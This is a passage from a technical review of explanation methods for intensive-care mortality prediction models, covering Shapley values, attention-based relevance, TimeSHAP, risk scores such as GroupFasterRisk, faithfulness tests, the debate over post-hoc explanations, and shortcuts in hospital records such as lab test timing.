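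The two-sign model has no values between "absent" and "present". The simplest smooth function through its four risks is F = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.20ab, where a is lactate and b is blood pressure. For this function, Integrated Gradients gives lactate 30 points and blood pressure 20, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods don't always agree. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the patient has (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the input with the value 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. They argued that Integrated Gradients is the natural choice among methods satisfying certain axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that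 later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, but patient records have no equivalent. A record full of zeros describes someone with no heartbeat, unless the developers rescaled the inputs so that zero means average. The straight line from the baseline to the patient's record also causes trouble. The mask in the MIMIC-III benchmark is 1 for a real measurement and 0 otherwise, so halfway along the line to a real measurement, the network receives a mask value of 0.5, which means neither measured nor missing.

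### Attention

Many newer networks contain attention layers, which compute how much each event in the record should draw on every other event. The layer turns each event into a query, a key and a value (three lists of numbers), and the attention weights are

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is their length, and softmax makes each row of weights positive with a sum of 1. Developers often display these weights as a heat map in which the most attended hours glow. The weights cost nothing extra, since the network computes them anyway.

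Reading attention weights as an explanation assumes that an event with a large weight had a large effect on the prediction. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that the weights leave out the value vectors and all the other layers. The weights also don't separate evidence for an outcome from evidence against it. A normal blood pressure may get a large weight because it lowers the predicted risk, but it would look the same as a warning sign on the heat map.

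Chefer and colleagues start from the output instead. They pass a fixed amount of "relevance" backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the parts that produced the result. In each attention layer they multiply the relevance R by the gradient of the chosen outcome with respect to the attention weights, keep only the positive products, and average over the layer's parallel "heads":

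Ā = I + mean[(∇A ⊙ R)⁺].

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the identity matrix I accounts for the connections that skip the layer. Multiplying the Ā of all the layers together gives each event's score. The method is often described as weighting the attention by its gradients, for example in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but the formula weights the relevance. The clinician sees a similar heat map, but specific to death or survival. Because the method drops the negative products, the map for death doesn't show what counted against that prediction.

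The method requires a network with attention, so Fan and colleagues added an attention layer to StageNet, a recurrent network for health records. Its AUROC for predicting death on MIMIC-IV fell from 0.958 to 0.944, which they regard as comparable.

### Methods for time series

An explainer that changes only an LSTM's latest measurements and holds its running summary of earlier hours fixed misses how those earlier hours affected the prediction. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *TimeSHAP* that an earlier explanation of an intensive-care mortality model was produced this way.

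TimeSHAP treats the record as a grid with variables as rows and time steps as columns. It scores a variable such as lactate by replacing its row with the training average, and a time step such as hour 30 by replacing its column. Kernel SHAP then calculates the Shapley values of the rows or columns. To save time, TimeSHAP groups early time steps into one block when their combined contribution falls below a set tolerance. It can also score single cells where the important rows and columns cross.

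Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a bank's fraud detector, where the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average and TimeSHAP could merge about 90% of a suspicious sequence into one block. Older events may matter more in patient records, since a cardiac arrest on the first day can stay relevant for a week. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to intensive-care patients who may acquire resistant bacteria. The adapted version explains the prediction at every time step using only the data up to that step, which suits a screen that updates during the stay.

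Three other methods define importance differently. One of them, Dynamask, learns a mask that assigns each cell a number between 0 and 1. It tries to fade out as many cells as possible while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged, and it penalizes abrupt changes in the mask from one hour to the next. The clinician sees the cells that the mask does not fade out.

FIT measures how far new observations shift the predicted distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two risks p and q, this is KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. Suppose the risk was 10% an hour ago and is now 60%, because lactate has risen and blood pressure has fallen. The full shift is KL(0.6, 0.1) = 0.75. With the new lactate alone, the risk would be 30%. The remaining shift is KL(0.6, 0.3) = 0.19, so lactate scores 0.75 − 0.19 = 0.56. With the new blood pressure alone, the risk would be 20%, so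 blood pressure scores 0.37. These scores don't show whether the risk rose or fell, and they depend on a forecast of what the unseen variable would have been. WinIT adds up the effects of removing a variable over a window of time, so its scores can reflect a fall in blood pressure that affects the prediction hours later.

### Counterfactuals, similar patients and concepts

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the patient's record that would have changed the model's answer. The program searches for the record x′ closest to the patient's record x whose predicted risk f(x′) is below the alert threshold t. With a threshold of 25%, the patient with abnormal lactate and blood pressure would get the message "with normal lactate, the predicted risk would be 20%". Normal blood pressure alone would lower the risk only to 30%, which is still above the threshold. This method compares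 the patient with the nearest patient below the threshold rather than with an average one.

Such a message only describes the model, although it sounds like advice. The search also needs rules about what can change. Without them, it may return the result that the patient would be safe if she were 40 years old, or pair a normal blood pressure with a drug dose that only a patient in shock would receive.

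Some methods explain a prediction by showing similar past patients instead of attributing it to particular features. The network represents each patient as a list of numbers just before making its final prediction, and the program retrieves the earlier patients whose lists are closest to the current patient's. A clinician might see that 18 of the 50 most similar patients died, and look through their records. This explains the prediction only if patients with similar lists also resemble each other medically, and it doesn't show which features made them similar.

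Concept-based methods explain predictions with terms such as "shock" or "kidney failure" instead of single measurements. In a concept bottleneck, the network first predicts the concepts and then calculates the risk from them alone, so a doctor who knows the kidneys are fine can correct a wrong prediction of kidney failure and see the new risk. Developers need labels for every concept to train such a network. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) works on a network that is already trained. An analyst supplies examples with and without the concept, finds the direction in the network that separates them, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the prediction. Analysts can also use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without labels. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies one to MIMIC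 and uses a language model to name the concepts afterwards.

### What a bar on the chart refers to

Hospital data complicate all of these methods, because an input labeled "lactate" may contain more than a laboratory result.

Yeo and colleagues use 135 variables over 48 hours of MIMIC-III data, which would fill 6,480 cells on an hourly grid. That is too many attributions to read one by one, so a display has to add them up by variable or by time. *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* shows each patient's SHAP values both ways. A total can hide effects that cancel out. If falling blood pressure added 15 points to the prediction in the morning and recovery removed 15 in the afternoon, the bar for blood pressure would be zero.

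Explanation methods can also be slow on large datasets. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in their MIMIC-IV mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME, and they call both infeasible. That is a fair objection for a developer who wants to audit a whole population, but a doctor at the bedside could tolerate the wait for one sample, which is about 8 seconds with SHAP and 2 with LIME.

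**Irregular sampling.** According to Yeo and colleagues, most explainers for time series need a measurement at every step, but clinical events are sparse and irregular. Their paper compares three ways to remove an event. Suppose the patient's mean blood pressure was 55 at 13:00 and 52 at 14:00. An explainer can delete the 14:00 reading, replace it with the training median (say 77), or replace it with the nearest reading from the same patient, 55. Deleting it gives the contribution of having a reading at all, and using the median gives the contribution of low pressure compared with a typical patient. Using the nearest reading gives only what the 14:00 value added to the 13:00 one, which is very little even if low pressure is the patient's main problem. Yeo and colleagues prefer the nearest reading because it keeps the altered record realistic.

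Explanations can give weight to imputed values, which the program fills in when there is no measurement. If the laboratory reports a lactate of 4.1 at 06:00 and nobody repeats the test, the benchmark program copies 4.1 into every later hour. A heat map may then show twelve hours of high lactate from one blood sample. Before anyone has measured the patient's glucose, the program uses a preset "normal" value, and the explanation may show that value lowering the patient's risk.

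The benchmark's mask indicates whether staff did each test. Staff order more tests when they are worried, so the mask's contribution to a prediction reflects a clinician's decision. If the explanation chart combines the mask and the value into one lactate bar, a doctor who ordered the test because the patient looked ill may mistake her own suspicion for independent evidence. Separate bars are clearer, but the explainer must still change the mask and the value together. Otherwise it gives the model a lactate result from a test that nobody did.

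Suppose high lactate and low blood pressure always occur together, so that 20% of patients have both and 80% have neither. The average risk in the two-sign model is then 20%, and a patient with both signs is 40 points above it. A program can hide her blood pressure by substituting a randomly chosen patient's value. Four times out of five, this pairs high lactate with normal blood pressure, a combination no patient in the data has. Computed this way, the Shapley values are 24 points for lactate and 16 for blood pressure.

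The program can instead choose only among patients who also have high lactate. All of them have low blood pressure, so either sign alone reveals the other, and each gets 20. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way but offer random substitution as a simplifying assumption. The choice matters most for an input the model ignores. If the model used lactate alone, random substitution would correctly give blood pressure no credit, while the other method would give it half, because the two signs occur together in these patients. The chart doesn't show which method was used.

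### Inherently interpretable models

A risk score avoids the second procedure, because its points are the model. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, describe GroupFasterRisk, a program that builds such scores from data. It fits a logistic regression whose weights must be whole numbers and which may use only a set number of variables:

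p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + w₀)/m)).

The inputs x record whether each measurement falls below certain cut-offs, w and w₀ are whole numbers, and m rescales the total so that rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. The program returns many scores that perform about equally well, and clinicians can choose among them.

On the published card with 15 variables, a 71-year-old patient gets 7 points for her age, 12 for an unplanned or non-surgical admission and 9 for being on a ventilator. She gets another 3 points for a highest heart rate of 112, 5 for a lowest systolic pressure of 65, 5 for a lowest breathing rate of 15, 5 for a highest blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test) of 30 and 4 for a highest blood oxygen pressure of 200. If the other variables score zero, her total is 50, which the card converts to a risk of 12.7%. The points are exact, but they are relative to a baseline patient who scores zero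 on every row. They also don't measure causes, so the 9 points for ventilation are not a reason to take her off the ventilator.

Readers can also spot mistakes on the card. One early version gave a lower risk to patients with the worst possible coma score, 3, than to patients with a 6. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of such patients in MIMIC-III. They added a constraint that the risk may only rise as the coma score worsens. The constrained models did slightly better on eICU.

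The table compares their scores for predicting death in hospital with OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IVa, which are older, established measures of how ill a patient is.

| Score | Variables | AUROC on MIMIC-III | AUROC on eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
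| APACHE IVa | 142 | Not available | 0.873 |

GroupFasterRisk was trained on MIMIC-III, which probably helped its results on that dataset, but it also beat OASIS and SAPS II on eICU. The MIMIC-III and eICU results aren't comparable, because the MIMIC-III patients had stayed at least 24 hours and the eICU patients at least 4 hours. Random forests had the highest AUROC in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, who nevertheless describe GroupFasterRisk's scores as on a par with black-box models. The random forests had about a million parameters, while GroupFasterRisk's scores had at most 82.

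Sparse regression works in a similar way without the whole numbers. LASSO, the usual method, adds λΣ|bᵢ| to the training penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A clinician can see from the temperature curve that risk rises at both ends. A plain GAM can't represent two signs that are worse together than their separate effects suggest. If it matched the first three risks in the two-sign model, it would give the patient with both signs a risk of 49% instead of 60%. Developers can add a term for the pair, but this adds another graph to read.

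*InstaSHAP* (2025) trained generalized additive models (GAMs) on 30 features from MIMIC and reports an average accuracy of 91.1% with ordinary training and 91.3% with a method that hides inputs at random. Accuracy is a weak measure here. If the outcome were as rare as death in MIMIC-III, a model that predicted survival for everyone would score 88.5%. Hiding inputs gave more consistent curves across repeated runs, which matters if clinicians will read them.

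The gap can be larger on other tasks. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicts length of stay from 217 features of 21,023 MIMIC-III admissions. LASSO explained 19% of the variation between patients, and a single decision tree 21%. Ten rules extracted from a large ensemble of trees explained 31%, so a readable model can predict much better when it is built from rules extracted from a complex one. *A comparison and analysis of explainable clinical decision making*, a thesis that used MIMIC-III, found that black-box models performed better overall than interpretable ones.

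Some designs combine built-in and post-hoc explanations. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, a logistic regression combines the outputs of two networks, one for vital signs and one for notes. Each network's contribution to a prediction can therefore be calculated exactly, but the doctor needs a post-hoc method to find out which words in the notes mattered.

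Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind GroupFasterRisk, has long argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than explained black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* leans toward explained black boxes. In its experiments, which are not specific to intensive care, a black box had an AUROC of 0.917 and a GAM had 0.900, and predictions rebuilt from the black box's explanations were nearly as accurate as its own. But the black box's lead of 0.017 on one dataset may not hold at a new hospital, because it is less than half the average drop of 0.037 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found when models were moved to one.

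## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model?

An intensive-care doctor would find it plausible if a chart attributed a patient's predicted risk of death to high lactate. The chart is faithful only if the model used lactate to make the prediction, which medical knowledge can't establish. If the model relied instead on how long the patient had been in hospital, the chart would be unfaithful. A chart showing length of stay would then be faithful, but the doctor might dismiss it.

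The card for a points-based score lists how many points each input adds, so anyone can check an explanation against it. A large neural network has no such list, so researchers test its explanations indirectly. They alter the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes as much as the explanation implies.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction when the top-ranked inputs are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only those inputs are kept. If f(x) is the predicted risk and T is the set of top-ranked inputs,

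comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T), and sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone).

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needs those inputs, and low sufficiency, because it needs little else. (The name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the inputs do suffice.)

The two-sign model from the previous section gives a risk of 10% with neither sign, 20% with low blood pressure only, 30% with high lactate only and 60% with both. For a patient with both signs, the signs can be ranked in two ways.

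| Ranked first | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 20% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Low blood pressure | 30% | 0.30 | 20% | 0.40 |

Ranking lactate first scores better on both measures, which agrees with the Shapley values of 30 points for lactate and 20 for blood pressure. But the measures depend only on the ranking, so a chart that gave lactate 49 points and blood pressure 1 would score the same. A good score therefore doesn't show that the bars have the right lengths.

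The measures can also contradict each other when inputs duplicate one another. Suppose a different model gives a 60% risk to anyone with either sign or both, and 10% to everyone else. For a patient with both, removing either sign leaves the risk at 60%, so comprehensiveness is 0, which suggests that the top-ranked sign doesn't matter. Keeping only one sign also gives 60%, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Vital signs and laboratory results overlap a lot, so real models probably behave like this sometimes.

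### Six methods on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues used both measures to compare six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV. They trained three networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). The networks were StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer, which is built mainly from attention layers. The method of Chefer and colleagues requires attention layers, so it could run on only six of the nine pairings of network and task.

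For each pairing, the team combined the measures into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). In the two-sign example, the score is 0.28 for ranking lactate first and 0.18 for ranking blood pressure first. They also scored a baseline that highlights inputs at random.

| Method | Pairings where it beat random | Pairings where it beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
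| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | n/a |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. GIM adjusts gradients to account for parts of a network that compensate for one another. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random highlighting in three pairings, and DeepLIFT's three all involved networks with attention.

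The evidence for Integrated Gradients is fairly strong, because it beat random highlighting everywhere and came close to the leader when it wasn't first. The evidence that Chefer is better still is weaker. Chefer led in four of the six pairings, but if the two methods were equally good, it would lead in at least four about a third of the time by chance. The pairings also aren't independent, since they share a database and two network designs. Chefer's clearer advantage is speed. Based on the team's reported speed ratios, it would need about 3 hours to explain the whole mortality task and Integrated Gradients between 40 and 50, compared with an estimated 300 for SHAP and 64 for LIME.

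Because of those running times, the team scored only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. They also ran LIME with only 200 altered copies of each record, which may be too few for a long record, so its poor result may be partly due to that setting. They acknowledge that sampling fewer points saves time but makes the explanations less faithful.

The transformer predicted the right category for length of stay 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet, and none of the three networks detected ketoacidosis well. An explanation of a bad prediction can still be faithful if it correctly describes how the model made it. The inputs also included ICD codes, and Fan and colleagues don't discuss label leakage. If a code for cardiac arrest came from the admission in question, a faithful explanation would rank it as the most important input, but the model would still be useless at the bedside.

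### Concepts that span several hours

The methods in that comparison score each input separately. Yeo and colleagues instead explain predictions with clinical concepts, using what they call a temporal island sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder works on a trained network without changing the network.

Inside the network, each measurement becomes a list of numbers that also reflects the measurements around it. The autoencoder arranges these lists in a grid of hours and variables and learns to rebuild the grid from a dictionary of 1,280 entries. Each entry can use only three variables to do this, and can be active only within four windows of time, the "islands". An island has the shape

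g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ is the hour at its center and σ sets its width. The autoencoder can use only 128 islands per patient, so it has to find patterns that many patients share. A second, smaller network, the selector, then learns which 64 islands matter most for each patient's prediction. Finally, a language model names each dictionary entry from its variables and some example patients.

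One entry, "vasopressor-dependent hyperlactatemia", combines slow capillary refill (a sign of poor circulation), high lactate and a drug that raises blood pressure. The odds of death were 6.6 times as high in patients for whom it was active. Other entries are odder. For example, the entry for severe metabolic acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because many of the patients with acidosis were diabetic.

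Yeo and colleagues tested the method on five networks, using 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The networks predicted death, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than seven days. They mainly measured comprehensiveness, summarized over removals of up to half of a patient's events. To remove an event, they replaced its value with the nearest value of the same variable from the same patient.

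The island method scored highest on this test for four of the five networks. On the first, it scored 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the runner-up, a gradient method called TSR. On the fifth, STraTS, it scored 0.016, compared with 0.071 for TSR. Yeo and colleagues attribute this lower score to the design of STraTS, which blends the variables so much that the dictionary can't separate them.

The method had an advantage in this comparison because its selector trains on an objective that resembles the test. It must find islands that reproduce the prediction by themselves and weaken it when they are missing. Gradients and attention weights get no such training. The objective doesn't fully explain the result, because a selector trained in the same way without the dictionary scored only 0.038 on predicting death in MIMIC-III, compared with 0.149 for the full method. The selector also contributes,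 since choosing islands by how active they were instead cut the average score on the first network from 0.086 to 0.037.

Some sufficiency results are negative. For one network predicting readmission on MIMIC-IV, keeping only the top tenth of events gave −0.052, so the prediction was stronger with a tenth of the real values than with all of them. This can happen if the explanation selects events that raise the predicted risk and omits those that lower it. Lower scores count as better, so this explanation scores better than one that reproduced the prediction exactly, which would get 0.

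Faithfulness can also change when accuracy doesn't. Yeo and colleagues applied a network trained on MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 onward, without retraining. Its AUROC for predicting death was 0.861 before and 0.864 after. The faithfulness score fell from 0.086 to 0.045 for Integrated Gradients, but only from 0.149 to 0.130 for the island method. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would miss a change like this in the faithfulness of its explanations.

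### What the clinicians rated

Four clinicians with at least ten years' experience rated 30 of the dictionary's labels on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were high, from 4.07 to 4.40, but they often disagreed about individual labels. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.11 to 0.47. Some clinicians objected to labels such as "cardiogenic shock" when the three variables couldn't distinguish one kind of shock from another.

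The clinicians saw the variables, the death rates and the example patients, and judged whether the name fitted them. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a name can fit its pattern perfectly even if the network hardly uses the pattern.

Yeo and colleagues also measured plausibility automatically, by checking whether an explanation highlights values that count as severe on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. On one of the transformers, WinIT scored higher than the island method on this measure (an AUROC of 0.611 against 0.589), but its faithfulness score was less than half as high (0.030 against 0.076). A weakness of the SOFA measure is that when a model correctly predicts survival because a patient's values are normal, a faithful explanation will highlight those normal values and so be rated implausible.

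The two goals conflicted when the team had to choose which layer of that transformer to explain. For predicting death on MIMIC-III, one layer gave a faithfulness score of 0.216 and the next gave 0.091. The team chose the layer with the lower score because explanations from the other were close to random on the SOFA measure for several tasks. The choice is understandable for a tool that clinicians have to read, but it cut the faithfulness score by more than half.

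### Patients who could not exist

Removal tests need a rule for replacing removed values, and the choice of rule affects which explanation method scores best. Yeo and colleagues repeated their test with three rules. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for the first network, averaged over tasks and databases.

| Method | Event deleted | Replaced by the training median | Replaced by the patient's nearest value |
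|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal islands | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Attention clearly beats Integrated Gradients when the test deletes events, but loses to it when the test uses the nearest value or the median. The island method comes first on four of the five networks with the nearest value, on two with deletion and on one with the median. With the median, Integrated Gradients or TSR comes first on the other four. Both methods used the median as their own baseline, so they had an advantage when the test used it too.

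The main objection to removal tests is that they give the model records of patients who could not exist. Deleting the blood pressure of a patient in shock leaves a record in which she receives powerful drugs to raise her blood pressure while nobody measures it. Replacing the pressure with the median makes it normal alongside a lactate level that suggests failing circulation. The network was not trained on such records, so a large change in its prediction may mean that the removed value was important, or only that the network reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar records.

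Suppose again, for the two-sign model, that high lactate and low blood pressure always occur together, so that real patients have both or neither. The predicted risks of 60% for both signs and 10% for neither then apply to real patients. The 20% for low blood pressure alone and the 30% for high lactate alone are predictions for patients who don't exist, and no training example affected them directly. A second model could swap those two figures and still give the same prediction as the first for every real patient. Yet an explanation that ranks lactate first would do better on the tests for the first model, while one that ranks blood pressure first would do better for the second.

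One could reply that the tests are right, because the two models do differ. But the difference matters more to an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails than to a doctor asking about a particular patient, since it never affects anyone with a complete record.

Replacing a value with the nearest reading keeps the record realistic but may change almost nothing. If a patient's lactate has been high all night, an explanation that correctly points to lactate gets a comprehensiveness near zero, even if the model depends on it entirely. Deleting the lactate readings or replacing them with the median would reveal that dependence but make the record unrealistic.

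The team also switched off concepts inside the network, which avoids editing the record. Switching off the 26 highest-ranked concepts changed the predicted risk of death by 17 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 when they switched off concepts in random order. This supports the ranking, although switching off concepts may put the network into an internal state that no real patient produces.

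### Comparison with the cause of an alarm

In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) tested explanations without altering records. They used data from adult wards at an Australian hospital, where an alarm system raises a red flag when a vital sign is dangerously abnormal and records which one. Their models predicted whether a red flag would occur in the next eight hours. For every correct prediction, they checked whether the top-ranked input came from the vital sign that later set off the alarm.

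The input that the explanation ranked first matched the trigger in 48% of cases for SHAP on an XGBoost model and in 69% for SHAP on a neural network. The match rate was 73% for deep Taylor decomposition on the same kind of network, a method that traces the network's output back neuron by neuron. Many of the mismatches came from explanations that ranked length of stay or another administrative item first, which can never match a vital sign. This happened in 37% of the XGBoost explanations, 13% of the network's SHAP explanations and 2.7% of the deep Taylor ones. Without these explanations, all three match rates were between 75% and 80%.

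Brankovic and colleagues compare explanations with the recorded trigger, which they call ground truth. The trigger records what went wrong with the patient, but doesn't show what the model relied on. The XGBoost model may have relied on length of stay, in which case an explanation that ranks it first is faithful but counts as an error. Similarly, if a model correctly used falling oxygen levels to predict a later drop in blood pressure, a faithful explanation would rank oxygen first and not match the trigger. The comparison is still useful because a nurse who sees the explanation wants to know what is about to go wrong. But the figures need a baseline, because if low oxygen caused most of the alarms, a chart that always ranked oxygen first would match most of them.

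The journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), has the subtitle "Untrustworthy but could be useful". The team explains "useful" in the 2023 version: a suggestion that is right half the time could help a clinician who knows little about the patient, while a clinician who already recognizes the pattern should treat it like any alternative diagnosis.

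### Disagreement between methods

Brankovic and colleagues also measured how often the explanation methods agreed with one another, on the ward data and on a second dataset about children's readmission to hospital. For the alarm predictions, they report that the methods agreed on the top input in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20% and on the top three in less than 3%, ignoring order. For readmission, the methods agreed on the top input in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. A chart usually shows more than one input, so two methods would nearly always give a clinician different charts.

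The 84% is hard to reconcile with the alarm comparison. If administrative items led 37% of the XGBoost explanations and 2.7% of the deep Taylor ones, the two methods could agree for at most about 66% of patients, assuming both explained the same patients. Perhaps the two calculations used different patients.

Contrary to what they argue, such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of the explanations are incorrect. Some of the comparisons were between explanations of different models, which can reach the same prediction from different inputs. Many of the inputs also overlap. If one chart lists the latest oxygen level and another lists the lowest recent one, a clinician would learn much the same from both.

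Even for the same model and patient, two methods can give different results and both be correct, because they define a contribution differently. In the earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, Integrated Gradients gave one input all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. A clinician can't choose between the results without knowing these definitions, which the chart doesn't show.

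Faithfulness scores don't necessarily settle such disputes, because people can also disagree about which test to use. On Yeo and colleagues' first network, the deletion results supported attention, while the median supported Integrated Gradients.

Researchers can test an explanation method directly by running it on a model whose workings they can read, such as a short logistic regression, and checking whether the explanation matches those workings. Failure is a good reason to reject the method, but success is weaker evidence because the method may still fail on a network with thousands of interacting inputs.

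### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

These problems have led some researchers to argue against relying on post-hoc explanations at all. In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued for interpretable models, partly because an explanation that approximates a model can differ from what the model does.

If a simple explanation matched the model for every patient, a hospital could use it in place of the model. If it doesn't match, it misdescribes the model for some patients, and a clinician can't tell which. This argument works best against methods such as LIME, which fit a simpler model to the complicated one. It is weaker against exact Shapley values, which are a true but incomplete summary of how the model's output depends on its inputs. Still, it gives hospitals a good reason to choose a readable model when one is about as accurate. Whether such a model exists has to be tested for each task,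 and the results on MIMIC-III are mixed.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a different argument in a 2021 paper on the "false hope" of current explanation methods in health care. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they argued that explanations can help people understand a model's general behavior but not its individual predictions. A user who sees one explanation often can't tell whether it is sensible and falls back on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor assumes the model recognized the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same place. This shows that an explanation isn't enough to verify the prediction it accompanies, but not that explanations of individual predictions are usually wrong.

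Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In a patient's record, an input such as glucose has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. She might also distrust a prediction if the explanation treats a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying.

The reply is right that records are easier to read than images, but that bears on whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Knowing what glucose means doesn't tell the doctor whether the model used it. If the explanation is unfaithful, she may reject a good prediction because it cites a factor the model didn't use, or accept a bad one because the stated reason looks sound. The meaning of "glucose" is also less clear than it seems, since a bar with that label may combine a measured value,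 a filled-in value and the fact that someone ordered the test.

On unreliability, Cinà and colleagues concede most of the criticism. They accept that some methods can be fooled, and that SHAP is vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The recommended defense is to keep unrealistic records out of its calculations, which is also what critics of removal tests want. They also advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible, so in practice they aren't far from Rudin. Their general defense is that every technology has ways of failing, and that researchers haven't abandoned p-values just because many people misuse them. This shows that known faults are not enough to justify giving up on explanations. It doesn't show that any current method is good enough for a bedside decision. (Cinà was a part-time employee of Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.)

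Cinà and colleagues also answer a third group of critics, who say that a model needs evidence from trials rather than an explanation, since doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. They call this a false choice, because developers can provide both. They suggest using explanations before a trial starts, to find and discard models that rely on clinically implausible inputs. Errors in the explanations do less harm at this stage, because a developer can look at thousands of explanations and test a suspicion by retraining the model without the suspect input. A doctor treating a single patient can't do either.

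## What shortcuts do models learn from hospital records, and do explanations reveal them?

A laboratory result appears in a patient's record only if someone ordered the test, and clinicians often order tests because they are worried. Records therefore reflect what staff do as well as how sick the patient is, and a model trained to predict death can use either. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome but reflects how staff deliver or record care rather than the disease. Unlike leaked labels, shortcuts are already in the record at the time of prediction, so filtering entries by time doesn't remove them.

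### The time of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the result and the timing of a laboratory test predict whether a patient is alive three years later. They studied 272 common tests, using data on all 669,452 patients treated at two other Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. They measured timing by the hour and weekday of the test and the time since the same patient's previous test of that kind.

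Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were less likely to survive (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors working at 4 a.m. mostly see sick patients, so a test ordered at that hour reflects their judgment that something is wrong. The time between tests shows the same effect. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and 97.4% among those with a low count after a gap of at least a year.

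After adjusting for age, sex and race, Agniel and colleagues found that whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which include cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine checkups. The researchers then looked at patients with two consecutive tests of the same kind. Timing or results helped predict survival for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them, including white cell count, creatinine and glucose. Results were the better predictor for lactate, hemoglobin and troponin.

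These figures probably overstate the effect in intensive care. Many of the patients were outpatients, so an early-morning test partly indicates that someone is in hospital. Adjusting for the setting weakened the link between hour and survival but did not remove it. In an intensive care unit, everyone is an inpatient and staff draw blood around the clock. The models were also deliberately simple, each using only one kind of test.

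The amount of data in a patient's record can also indicate how sick the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Severely ill patients, in the fourth class of a standard physical health scale, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in the healthiest class.

### Predicting death from the bill

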